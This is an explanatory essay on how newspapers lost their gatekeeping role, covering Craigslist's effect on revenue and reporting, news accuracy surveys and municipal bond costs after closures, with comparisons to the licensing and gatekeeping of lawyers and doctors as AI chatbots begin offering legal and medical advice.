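# What the Decline of Newspaper Gatekeeping Predicts for AI Legal and Medical Advice

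## What gatekeepers do in news, law and medicine

For most of the twentieth century, people in rich countries learned about public events from newspapers and broadcasters, whose editors decided what to print or air. The internet let readers, advertisers and writers reach one another without those editors, and newspapers lost much of their income and audience. AI chatbots now let people bypass lawyers and doctors in a similar way. A tenant with an eviction notice or a parent with a feverish child can type a question and get an answer at once. Economists use the term "disintermediation" for removing the middleman between the producer and the user of a service.

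Gatekeeping declined first in news, so the news record is an obvious place to look for a forecast about legal and medical advice. How reliable that forecast is depends on how closely editors resemble lawyers and doctors. Scholars call all three gatekeepers, meaning people or institutions that decide what information reaches the public or which actions can go ahead. But the term has separate histories in communication research and the economics of law, and scholars in the two fields had different powers in mind. An editor can keep information from readers, while a doctor can keep both information and drugs from a patient. Lawyers fall between the two, closer to editors than most people would guess.

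### From the dinner table to the wire desk

In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), the psychologist Kurt Lewin studied why American families ate what they did. In 1942 his staff interviewed 107 housewives in a midwestern town of about 60,000 people. Lewin reasoned that families eat most of the food that reaches their table, so explaining what they eat means explaining how it gets there. Food arrives through channels (the shop, the garden, home canning, deliveries), and the person who decides what enters each one is the gatekeeper. In these families the gatekeeper was nearly always the wife, who controlled every channel except the garden and usually had a say there too.

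Lewin added that when one channel is blocked, people may use others more. For example, families may eat in restaurants more often when cooking at home gets difficult. A gatekeeper's power therefore depends on how many other channels are available. A mother who refuses to buy cake has limited control over whether her child eats it if the child has pocket money and passes a bakery on the way to school.

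In his last article, Lewin remarked that news items also travel through channels with gates. David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964), first published in 1950, studied one such gatekeeper, "Mr. Gates", the wire editor of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. Mr. Gates, a man in his forties, chose the national and international stories from what three news agencies sent him. For a week in February 1949, he kept every dispatch he rejected and, after finishing his pages at one in the morning, wrote his reason on each. He used 1,297 of the roughly 12,400 column inches he received, about a tenth.

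Mr. Gates rejected 18 dispatches as "B.S.", 16 as "Propaganda" and another because he didn't care for suicide stories. Asked about his prejudices, he named Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". That week all three agencies carried an American cardinal's complaint about press coverage of Cardinal Mindszenty's trial, and Mr. Gates rejected it each time. White attributed this to resentment at criticism of the agencies. The remark about Rome suggests that prejudice against the Catholic Church is another possible explanation, though Mr. Gates gave the trial itself plenty of space.

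White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective", but his own tally suggests that practical constraints may also explain many of the choices. The editor dismissed the event as not worth reporting in 423 cases, and cited lack of space, timing, distance or a better version from a rival agency in 910. Lack of space is not a neutral reason, though, since something else got the space. White also studied only one editor for one week. *Gatekeeping in Transition* recounts that critics soon pointed to the institutions and newsroom routines behind such choices, and to how much of the work was something other than picking stories.

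Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos, two communication scholars, treat gatekeeping as the whole process of cutting countless bits of information down to the few messages that reach people, including how those messages are shaped. Wallace (2017), who builds on their work, describes it as control over what reaches society and over the framing of social reality. Tandoc points out in *Journalism as Gatekeeping* that the metaphor dates from a time when audiences had few news sources and journalists had little space. Somebody had to throw out nine-tenths of the copy to fit the space, and readers with few other sources were unlikely to learn of a story Mr. Gates had rejected.

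### Selecting, checking, correcting, answering

An editor selects stories, verifies them, corrects mistakes and answers for errors. White observed the first of these functions, selection. Verification means checking a statement before passing it on, and *Countering the Mosaic of Threats to Press Functions* (Levi, 2024) counts it among the core values of journalism, along with completeness, investigation and context. Correction means telling the audience about a mistake, which a publisher can do properly only if the same people are still reading. Answering for errors means that an identifiable person or firm bears the consequences, such as a lawsuit, a dismissal or a damaged reputation. The last two functions are part of accountability, the arrangements that make someone identifiable answer for an error, correct it and compensate for it.

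The functions are easy to separate. Mr. Gates selected stories all night but could verify little. He could compare three agencies' versions of an event, but by his own account he did so for clarity, conciseness and angle. Reporters and bureau chiefs had already done most of whatever checking took place. A reader who bypasses an editor like him and reads the agency's dispatch loses the selection but keeps the checking. With an anonymous post, the reader may lose both and have no one to complain to.

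The United States has never licensed journalists, and the First Amendment would be an obstacle to any law requiring a licence. Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese (2025) note in *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* that journalism, unlike law and medicine, requires no licence or training, which is why the sociologist Andrew Abbott called it a "permeable occupation". Editors controlled information because rival papers were difficult to print and deliver, and no legal barrier kept competitors out once that difficulty went away.

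### What lawyers and doctors owe

Lawyers and doctors also select and verify information, but for one person at a time. Møller and colleagues explain that Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis (gathering the facts of the client's problem), inference (reasoning towards a remedy) and treatment. A newspaper doesn't diagnose individual readers, so it can report that a drug can damage the liver but doesn't find out which readers drink.

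In the United States, the states license lawyers and doctors, usually after a professional degree and examinations, and can take the licence away. Doctors also need supervised clinical training and may have to keep studying to keep their licence. Practitioners owe each client or patient a duty of care, which roughly means using the skill that a reasonably competent colleague would use in the same circumstances. If a practitioner falls below that standard and harms someone, that person can sue for malpractice and recover money. A medical board or a state's bar authorities can also discipline a practitioner, even when no client or patient has sued or lost anything.

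Lawyers must also keep their clients' secrets, and courts will not ordinarily force them to reveal what a client told them when seeking advice. Doctors have a similar duty with more exceptions; they must report certain infections, for example. Confidentiality protects privacy, but it also affects reliability, which is how often advice is correct and complete enough for the person who acts on it, because a patient who hides how much he drinks will get worse advice even from an excellent doctor.

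Lawyers also have duties to people other than their clients. Rule 3.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids a lawyer to bring a claim without a basis that is "not frivolous". *The Devolution of the Legal Profession* (Gilson, 1990) quotes the statesman and lawyer Elihu Root, who thought about half of a decent lawyer's practice was telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop". Newspapers have no comparable duty to dissuade their readers from anything.

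### Why states license advice, and what it costs

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) uses petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose qualities everyone knows. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a patient who recovers doesn't know whether the pills helped, and a client who loses a case doesn't know whether a better lawyer could have won it.

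*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure can undertreat, overtreat, or do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites an estimate that 10 percent more surgeons per head is associated with about 3 percent more operations, other things equal. Neither figure proves bad faith, since doctors' families may be healthier and surgeons may settle where there are more patients.

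The standard case for licensing starts from this ignorance. If buyers cannot tell good work from bad, they will not pay extra for good work, and the people who do it drop out of the market because their costs are higher. A licence sets a minimum standard that buyers could not enforce for themselves, though a fairly low one. The surgeons in the Swiss study were presumably licensed, and an examination screens out people who don't know medicine without changing what a surgeon earns by operating.

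Licensing is also only one possible remedy. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, ordinary price competition keeps experts honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. Having one expert do both diagnosis and repair must be cheap enough that customers stay with the expert who diagnosed the problem. Finally, either customers must be able to verify which treatment they got, or experts must be liable for treatments that fail.

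Suppose a minor repair costs a garage $100 and a major repair costs it $400, and the customer can see which one the garage did. If the garage charges $150 and $450, it makes $50 either way and has no reason to lie about what the car needs. If it charges $150 and $600, it makes $200 on the major repair, so it will often claim that a car needs one when a minor repair would do. If the customer can't see the work but can refuse to pay until the car runs, charging one flat price for both repairs removes the reason to lie, because the bill no longer depends on what the garage says it did.

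Law and medicine fit these conditions badly. Patients differ, and a bad outcome is weak evidence of bad work, since some people die despite excellent care and some good cases lose. Liability catches only some of the bad work, so licensing is still useful.

Critics reply that licensing raises prices by limiting the number of sellers, and that people who already hold licences benefit from strict entry requirements and often help write them. *Now without Prescription*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for smaller government, applies a similar argument to drugs. It concedes that a gatekeeper is often worth having, but argues that government prescription rules do more harm than good because they add expense and delay and keep people from safe, effective medicines, often for decades.

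The force of the criticism depends on the client. Licensing protects people who would otherwise have hired someone worse, but it does nothing for people who cannot afford a licensed adviser and are not allowed to hire a cheaper, unlicensed one. For them, the cheaper adviser should be compared with what they would otherwise do, which is often to consult no professional (the no-advice baseline). An adviser who is much worse than a good lawyer may still be better than none.

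### The power to refuse

Licences determine who may give legal or medical advice. Lawyers and doctors can sometimes also stop something from happening, a power editors never had over readers.

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. His gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Gilson gives the example of a company that wants to sell securities privately, without registering them. The sale typically needs a lawyer's opinion that an exemption applies, so a lawyer who declines to write one can block it, and nobody has to catch and punish the company afterwards. This works only if the wrongdoer needs the service, the gatekeeper can spot misuse in advance and is willing to turn away the fee, and clients accept gatekeepers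 who do so.

This is control over action, the power to allow or refuse a step that needs permission. Gatekeepers gradually lose control over information once other channels open, as in Lewin's families, but they can keep control over action however much information is freely available, as long as a third party, such as a pharmacist or the buyer of the securities, requires the signature.

Gatekeeping can survive without working well. In *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, Darrow (2014) applies Kraakman's framework to doctors, who can withhold prescriptions. He grants that it fits loosely, because a doctor who declines to prescribe is keeping a possible victim away from the drug company more than withdrawing support from it. He focuses on legal drugs that do little good, and says doctors prescribe them because sales representatives supply much of what doctors know about new drugs, doctors seldom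 consider price, and writing a prescription takes less time than talking about diet.

Patients also ask for drugs by name, and Darrow cites evidence that sales often jump after advertising aimed at the public. So information can affect the actions that gatekeepers control. A patient who knows which drug to request, or which symptoms to mention, probably has a better chance of getting the drug.

### A column, a nurse, a pill and a lawsuit

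A newspaper's health column involves control only over information. An editor picks the topic, somebody probably checks the facts, and the paper can print a correction under its own name. But the writer can't question individual readers or stop them from doing anything. This is true even when the writer is a licensed doctor, because the readers are not her patients.

A friend who is a nurse has neither kind of control, since anyone who dislikes her answer can ask somebody else. But she is trained and can ask follow-up questions, so she may be more reliable than the column on a particular person's problem. She is much less accountable than the column, because nobody keeps a record of a chat in the kitchen and few people would sue a friend over one. People were bypassing doctors in this way long before chatbots existed. Chatbots can also ask follow-up questions, and they have no licence that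 could be revoked.

Anyone can read about a prescription drug, but they need a prescription to buy it. Darrow notes that section 14 of the package insert describes the drug's clinical trials, often in language that even doctors find hard. Doctors control access because the law requires a prescription, and their superior knowledge alone would not sustain that control. If regulators move a drug to over-the-counter sale, doctors lose that control the same day, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

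A self-represented litigant ("pro se" in American usage) goes to court without a lawyer and needs no lawyer's permission to file. In *Faretta v. California* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the right to represent oneself in federal courts to a 1789 statute, and Gillam (2025) treats the right as beyond question. Only lawyers, however, may act for other people. The Fifth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, wrote that a party may appear for himself or through an attorney but "cannot be represented by a nonlawyer". That rule can apply even to parents who sue on behalf of their children, and Gillam wants state legislatures to let these parents proceed without a lawyer.

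This is hard to reconcile with Gilson's picture of lawyers as gatekeepers of the courts. He argues that a lawsuit with any chance of success needs a professionally prepared complaint, so lawyers can stop suits whose only purpose is to impose costs on a rival. He admits that this is "stylized history" with no reliable data behind it. For companies the barrier is partly legal, because federal courts require them to appear through a lawyer. For individuals, what looks like control over action is almost entirely control over information, because the court will take a complaint from anybody, but many people stayed out because they didn't know how to write one.

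Software that can draft a complaint good enough to survive a defendant's first request to throw it out would open this gate without any change in the law. Judges would then have to screen suits after they are filed. Gilson thought courts were poorly placed to do this, because courts that fear punishing honest but novel claims end up penalising only suits with no arguable legal basis, and most abusive suits can be given one.

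## How newspapers lost their revenue and their control of distribution

The presses and delivery vans that kept rival publishers out of a town also made its newspaper the easiest way to reach most residents. Anyone with a car to sell or a job to fill had little choice but to advertise in it. Readers paid a single price for those advertisements together with football results, council news and foreign news.

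### What paid for the reporting

Readers provided only a small part of newspapers' revenue. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) cites industry figures showing that US newspapers took in $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers in 2000. Classified ads, the short notices people place to sell a car or let a flat, made up 40 percent of the advertising revenue. Classifieds therefore brought in about 33 percent of total revenue, other advertising 49 percent and readers 18 percent.

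Classified ads cost newspapers little to produce because the advertisers wrote them, but reporting is expensive. A story about a road-repair contract that takes a journalist a month to report costs a month's salary, and it may not sell a single extra copy. Newspapers paid for this kind of reporting with the profits from classifieds, an arrangement economists call a cross-subsidy.

The bundle also brought politics to people who hadn't asked for it. In surveys of about 100,000 Americans from 1999 to 2001, 63 percent said they read the general news section, 38 percent sport and 34 percent classifieds, and people who read classifieds tended not to read the news. Gregory Martin, one of the three economists, says in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) that most people don't choose to follow politics, but they came across it because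 the paper printed it alongside things they did care about.

Calling advertising revenue a "subsidy" may be slightly unfair to reporters, because an owner whose advertisers pay for every extra reader has a commercial reason to fund journalism that attracts readers. *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2017) models a newspaper that chooses the size of its newsroom and serves readers who differ in how much serious journalism they want. When advertisers will pay less, the newspaper has less reason to produce that journalism. The paper also studies France, where television began to carry advertisements in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Djourelova and colleagues, French newspapers responded with less journalism-heavy content, decades before the web. Whether advertising is seen as a subsidy or a commercial incentive, losing it can shrink reporting even when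 readers want it as much as before.

### Craigslist arrives one city at a time

Craigslist, a website for classified ads, started in San Francisco in 1995 and began opening local sites outside the Bay Area in 2000. It covered 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Most ads were free. The site carried no news or display advertising (the larger, designed ads that run beside articles), so it competed with only one part of the newspaper bundle, the classifieds. Because it reached some cities years before others, economists could compare newspapers in cities it had just entered with those in cities it had not yet reached.

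Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, used this to study prices. They paid particular attention to newspapers that employed a manager for classified ads, a sign that those newspapers relied on them. At these newspapers, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, classified rates fell by 20.7 percent, circulation by 4.4 percent and display rates by 3.1 percent, while subscription prices rose by 3.3 percent. So the damage spread from classified ads to the rest of the bundle. The rise in subscription prices is doubtful, though, because Djourelova and colleagues didn't find it in fuller data.

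Other people gained much of what newspapers lost. Seamans and Zhu estimate that people who placed classified ads saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. In *Does Online Search Crowd Out Traditional Search and Improve Matching Efficiency?*, Kroft and Pope (2014) found that Craigslist also lowered the rental vacancy rate but had no effect on unemployment.

Five billion dollars is only about a quarter of what newspapers earned from classifieds in 2000 alone. Their annual advertising revenue was $23 billion lower by 2010, so Craigslist cannot have been most of the problem. Its effect on newspapers matters here because it shows how they behave when they lose a profitable part of the bundle.

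Djourelova, Durante and Martin traced that behaviour at more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010, leaving out three national titles. Craigslist tended to open first in large, well-connected places. But among places with similar populations and internet provision, the local paper's staff and circulation didn't predict when Craigslist would arrive, and staff numbers showed no unusual decline beforehand. This is evidence against the possibility that Craigslist opened first where newspapers were already in trouble.

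After Craigslist arrived, the average paper lost about 1.2 of its 21 listed jobs, or 6 percent. Papers with a classifieds manager lost about 14 percent, and the others lost almost nothing. The staff lists come from a trade yearbook that names mainly managers and editors, so the study doesn't measure the loss of reporters directly.

Political coverage took more than its share of the cuts. Compared with other papers, the classified-reliant ones lost about 0.15 politics editors each, from an average of 0.63, while sports and entertainment editors largely kept their jobs. The politics category is loose because it includes anyone with "city" or "local" in the job title. But mentions of local members of Congress and candidates also fell, by about 30 percent at classified-reliant papers according to the 2021 working paper. The safer figure is the average fall of 12 percent that Butts gives for the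 published version (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025).

Martin explains that local politics costs much more to cover than sport and doesn't attract many readers. The working paper added that a newspaper can get national politics from the news agencies, as Mr. Gates did, but has to cover its own congressional district itself. That explanation is now less certain, because Butts reports declines in coverage of national politicians as well, whereas the working paper found no fall in coverage of national party leaders.

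The papers kept printing as many pages as before, and Craigslist didn't measurably reduce the number of papers. But circulation per head fell by about 4 percent at the papers that relied heavily on classified ads. The people who stopped reading were mostly those whose age, education and income suggested they were likely to read the news pages. Economists found no sign that these people turned to news websites instead.

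They conclude that readers left because the newspaper had got worse. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, since they had to infer people's interests from demographic data. If they are right, a newspaper that loses advertising can pay for fewer editors, so it gets thinner and loses readers, which reduces its advertising further.

Display advertising was the larger part of the business, and much of it later went to Google and Facebook. That loss is harder to study because both companies reached the whole country at about the same time, leaving few towns without them for comparison.

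### How much has gone

The standard counts of American local news come from an annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026) reports that 238 counties had no local news source in the 2026 survey. That was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest one-year rise in at least five years. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, or nearly three a week. Most of the figures for the longer period come from *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025).

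| | 2005 | Latest count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspapers | 8,891 | about 5,400 (2026) | Metzger; Local News Initiative |
| Dailies | 1,566 | nearly 900 (2026) | Metzger; Local News Initiative |
| Print circulation | about 120 million | about 38 million (2025) | Metzger |
| Newspaper jobs | over 360,000 | 91,550 (2024) | Metzger |
| Counties without local news | just over 150 | 238 (2026) | Metzger; Local News Initiative |

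The jobs total includes printing, delivery and sales. For journalists alone, *Research on Local News*, by the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, reports more than 75 percent fewer local journalists since 2002 and 62 percent fewer newspaper newsroom staff per 100,000 people. The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly, but by either one, most of the people who did the reporting are gone.

Counts of counties without local news, or "news deserts", need to be read with care. Almost 70 percent of the papers that vanished between 2005 and 2025 were in mainly urban counties, where residents usually had another outlet. But nearly 80 percent of the counties without any local news are rural. A county with a single outlet, however thin, also doesn't count as a news desert. The *Southern Illinoisan*, for example, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.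 What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) accepts that counting by county may suit much of the country but argues that it fails in the site's own area.

Some closures had causes other than the internet. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18 percent in the year before the 2026 survey, and some owners retired and couldn't find a buyer. The *Aurelia Star* in Iowa closed after the county board stopped publishing its public notices there. Those notices were another part of the bundle that helped pay for the rest, and the paper lost them without an online rival taking them.

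### Who decides what people see now

Newspapers lost control of distribution as well as advertising. Online readers often arrive through a search engine or a social-media feed, and the company that runs it decides which headlines come first. In a 2025 Medill poll of people in the Chicago area, 40 percent said they got news from a smartphone "all the time," compared with 5 percent for a printed paper. Nearly a third got news from individual creators on social media. *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) described print as a niche product, although people still said they were strongly interested in local news.

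Nobody needs an editor's approval to post, so gatekeeping over publication has more or less disappeared. Platforms now control which articles get attention. Unlike Mr. Gates, a search engine leaves nearly everything available, but readers are unlikely to see an article on the fifth page of results.

Ranking is a narrower job than editing. Platforms order items largely by what each user seems likely to want, and they remove or label some material. They don't ordinarily check quotations or make sure that everyone who saw a false story also sees the correction. Whoever produced the item, whether a newspaper or an unknown individual, remains responsible for that work. Platforms took over selection, and Google and Facebook took much of the advertising that had paid for the checking, without taking on the cost of a newsroom.

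Publishers that depend on platforms for readers are vulnerable when those readers stop coming. Page views at 100 of the largest newspapers' websites fell by more than 45 percent on average in the four years to 2025, and only 11 of the papers gained page views. *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (Editor & Publisher, 2026) reports a 50 percent drop in traffic to local papers' sites. National outlets have also lost traffic. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that US visits to top news sites fell by about 30 percent between November 2024 and August 2026.

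Many publishers blame AI summaries, the short answers that search engines now place above their lists of links. This is plausible because a reader who gets the answer on the results page has less reason to open the article. If the reader doesn't open it, the newspaper gets no advertising money from the visit, even if its reporting supplied the answer. Summarizing is also closer to editing than ranking links is, because the software chooses what to include and how to word it.

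The evidence on how many visits news sites lose to AI summaries is still poor. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*, reports an analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette in which AI tools supplied 0.4 percent of visits to the 50 largest US news sites. That figure leaves out the visits people no longer make because a summary was enough, so the loss could be large even though AI tools send few visits.

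CNN's visits from search are more suggestive. They fell by 61 percent between July 2024 and July 2026, while total traffic to the 50 largest sites fell by 37 percent. One would expect search traffic to fall more steeply if summaries kept readers on the results page. But CNN had the worst fall among the ten biggest sites, and July 2024 was an extraordinary month for news, with an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Flynn and Fischer's comparison also starts in an unusual month, November 2024, when the election took place.

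Medill's researchers say only that newspaper traffic fell while AI was spreading in search. Their four-year window opened in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the total doesn't show when readers left. To isolate the effect of AI summaries, researchers would have to compare similar searches with and without them, and traffic totals don't allow that comparison. The summaries are probably making an existing decline worse, by an unknown amount.

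### What grew instead

Some publishers have done well. The *New York Times*, which rebuilt the bundle by selling news together with games, recipes and sports coverage, passed ten million subscribers in 2023. Few papers can copy this, because fewer than one in five Americans pay for news and a county paper can't spread the cost of an investigation over readers in every state, as a national paper can. Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, reports that executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old newspaper chain, told staff in November 2026 that the local journalism behind the company was no longer a viable business model.

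Small publishers can still find readers. Traffic to the *Cornell Daily Sun*, a student paper, rose by almost 500 percent in September 2026, according to *Traffic is declining for local newspapers* (Culpepper, 2026), though a one-month spike won't fund many salaries. The *Colorado Sun* is a better example of a lasting replacement. Journalists mostly from the *Denver Post* founded it in 2018. *The Costs of the Newsroom Without the Room* (Spinner, 2026) notes that, without an office, it won a national Edward R. Murrow Award in 2025 and a regional public service prize twice in a row.

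Medill's researchers identified 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). About 75 of them opened in the last year, less than half the number of newspapers that closed. Many rely on donations, a new kind of subsidy. Forty-four percent of stand-alone digital news sites are non-profits, and donors are giving more to local news.

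Donors' money and digital start-ups are both concentrated in cities. More than 90 percent of digital-only local news sites are in metropolitan counties, which tend to be richer and better educated than the counties that have lost their papers. Rebuild Local News estimates that in 90 percent of the communities that lost a newspaper, no digital start-up has taken its place.

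## What happened to reporting, editing and local scrutiny

Fewer journalists can mean fewer original stories, more mistakes in the stories that remain, or worse behaviour by officials and companies that no longer expect a reporter to notice. These effects can occur separately, though writers on the decline of newspapers often treat them as one. A newspaper with careful copy editors but no reporter at council meetings may print few errors and still miss what the council does. A reporter who attends every week may deter the mayor from hiring a cousin, even if the resulting stories contain mistakes.

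Economists have measured what happens to local government and local companies after a newspaper closes, but nobody seems to have produced a comparable before-and-after measure of accuracy.

### Less reporting and more copying

Newspapers that relied on classified ads covered local politicians less after Craigslist arrived. Coverage also shrinks at papers about to close. In *Financing dies in darkness*, the finance scholars Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) searched the archives of dailies that later disappeared. Until two years before the end, the average paper ran about 150 articles a year that mentioned both local government and a budget. It ran 130 in the year before the one in which it closed and 80 in its final year, though papers that closed mid-year had fewer months in which to publish. Football coverage, which was about five times as large, fell by a similar proportion.

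The number of articles online is a poor guide to the amount of reporting, because copying an article takes seconds. For *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything the main French news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents. Their software sorted the documents into 25,000 news stories and identified the outlet that published each one first. It then compared every article with the earlier ones on the same story and marked the passages that matched word for word.

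On average, a story reached a second outlet's readers 169 minutes after the first outlet published it, but in a quarter of cases this took less than four minutes, which is too little time to check much. Only 32.6 percent of the text was original, and the slowest articles were nearly twice as original as the fastest.

Much of the copied text came from news agencies, which sell it for that purpose. Mr. Gates filled his pages with agency copy in 1949, so the low share of original text partly reflects how newspapers have long worked. Excluding agencies, outlets copied about 16 percent of their text from competitors. That is a minimum, because the software missed anything a journalist had reworded. The data cover only one year, so they don't show whether copying has increased.

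Only 3.4 percent of the documents named the competitor they had copied, which affects corrections as well as credit. If the first outlet corrects an error an hour after publishing, several copies may already be online, and most of their readers don't know where the story came from.

Copying also reduces the reward for reporting. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text attracted between 45 and 61 percent of the audience. It would have attracted about a third if readers had chosen articles at random, and it did better partly because people shared original articles more often on Facebook and Twitter. The range is rough because the researchers inferred readership from those shares. Even if the figure was 61 percent, copied text took nearly two-fifths of the audience, at almost no cost to the outlets that copied it.

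### How accurate newspapers were

Since the 1930s, researchers have measured newspaper accuracy by asking the people who appear in a story what it got wrong. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer ran the largest such survey before the worst of the newsroom cuts. Researchers sent questionnaires about 22 newspapers to 400 sources in each of 20 American markets over two years, according to NewsWatch's *New revelation* (2007). Maier wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that the error rate was among the highest in seven decades of such research.

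The journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces Maier's list of the surveys:

| Year | Stories checked | Errors per story | Stories with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1936 | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
| 1965 | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
| 1967 | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| 1968 | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| 1974 | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
| 1980 | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| 1999 | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2005 | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

"Error" here covers misspelled names and wrong ages, but also, as the journalism magazine AJR explained, distorted quotations, omissions and hype. If only factual errors are counted, the 2005 figure drops to nearly half of stories. The people in a story aren't neutral judges of it, since a councillor may call an accurate but embarrassing quotation distorted. They also can't spot mistakes about subjects they don't know, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

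The surveys in the table give little support to the conclusion Porlezza and Russ-Mohl draw from them, that errors have been increasing for 70 years. The rate in 1968 was almost the same as in 2005, and it fell by 13 points between 1968 and 1980. Most of the samples were also small. The 1965 survey covered 143 stories, so chance alone could move its result by about eight points in either direction. It is safer to conclude that, throughout the decades when newspapers were rich, roughly half of their stories contained something that a person in the story considered wrong. Using the same method, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl found factual errors in 60 percent of Swiss stories and 52 percent of Italian ones, compared with 48 percent in the United States.

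Newspapers rarely corrected these errors. In Maier's study of corrections, as reported by Slate, about 69 percent of 3,600 sources replied and identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers corrected 23 of those stories, less than 2 percent. Most of the errors were minor, and an editor can't correct a mistake that nobody reports, but only four of the 130 sources who asked for a correction got one. Most American editors and reporters still believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to Nieman Lab (2009).

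After Maier's survey, newspapers cut many of the copy editors who check names, arithmetic and implausible claims before publication. The *New York Times* eliminated its stand-alone copy desk in 2017, and several chains moved the work to regional hubs, where editors are less likely to notice a wrong street name. Errors have probably increased, but no one appears to have repeated the survey at American papers since those cuts, so the size of any increase is unknown.

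Other evidence doesn't show how accurate news coverage is. In Pew Research Center's *Press Accuracy Rating Hits Two Decade Low*, only 29 percent of Americans said that news organisations generally get the facts straight, but that measures trust, not accuracy. Researchers can compare coverage with official records on a few subjects, such as unemployment. For most stories, as an essay on MediaWell points out, checking the facts takes evidence and expertise that researchers don't always have.

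### What lenders charge after a closure

American towns, counties and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds. Investors demand a higher interest rate, or yield, when they are less sure of being repaid. Gao and colleagues used these yields to estimate what a newspaper's scrutiny is worth.

They identified 204 closures between 1996 and 2015 in counties with at most three daily papers. They compared bonds issued at least three years after each closure with bonds from counties in the same state and year that had kept their papers. They chose the three-year gap because this market reacts slowly. They adjusted for each bond's size, length and credit rating, and for the county's population, income and job growth.

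After a newspaper closed, yields on new municipal bonds were 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher. This is a small effect, about an eighth of the gap between the safest municipal bonds and the highest-rated junk bonds. The average bond issue was about $65 million and ran for about ten years, so the extra cost was roughly $360,000. Campaigners often quote $650,000, which assumes a rise of ten basis points. That is closer to the 10.6-point rise for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project, such as a hospital.

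A town's decline may both close its newspaper and damage its credit, so Gao and colleagues compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that still had its own paper. A regional slump should raise yields in both counties, but they rose by 6.4 basis points in the county that lost its paper and barely changed in the neighbouring one. A slump confined to one county could also produce that pattern, but this is less likely because closures didn't predict later changes in a county's employment or wages.

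They also looked at counties with at least four newspapers, where one closure leaves plenty of reporters in place. Yields didn't rise significantly there, but they did in counties with fewer papers. If economic decline were responsible, yields should have risen in both groups. The test is sensible, but only about a dozen of the closures were in counties with four or more papers.

A further test uses Craigslist, whose arrival nearby raised the chance of a newspaper closure by about ten percentage points and has no obvious effect of its own on a county's credit. Gao and colleagues calculate that yields rose by four to six basis points through this channel. This is the effect of Craigslist arriving, so it isn't comparable with their main result for closures, although the figures are similar. Because Craigslist's arrival led to an extra closure only about one time in ten, each closure would have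 to add between 44 and 61 basis points to explain the whole rise. That is more than the gap between the safest bonds and the highest-rated junk bonds.

More likely, Craigslist also weakened the papers that survived, as Djourelova and colleagues found, so lenders lost some coverage in the other nine counties too. Lost journalism would still be the cause. But the test can't isolate the effect of a closure, and the comparison with neighbouring counties is better evidence.

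A bond insurer promises to repay investors if the government can't, so investors who hold an insured bond have little reason to care who is watching the government. Newspaper closures had no significant effect on insured bonds before 2008. The financial crisis then ruined or weakened most of the insurers, and afterwards insured bonds in counties that had lost a paper paid 6.6 basis points more. One would expect this if investors thought default had become more likely.

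Lenders may have been right to charge local governments more after newspapers closed. After closures, county governments employed about four more people per 1,000 residents and collected about $85 more in tax per resident, although these figures come from a simpler comparison between counties. Governments also sold more of their bonds through private negotiation with a bank, which usually costs more than an open auction. Alternatively, governments may have behaved as before, and lenders charged more because they knew less. Prices for the same bond varied by about 5 percent more after a closure, which suggests investors were less well informed. Both explanations are probably partly true.

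The effect on general obligation bonds, which governments repay from taxes, was about two basis points and not statistically significant. About half of the papers that dropped out of the data had stopped publishing daily but had not closed, though excluding them made little difference. When two papers merged, yields didn't rise significantly, perhaps because most of the reporters stayed.

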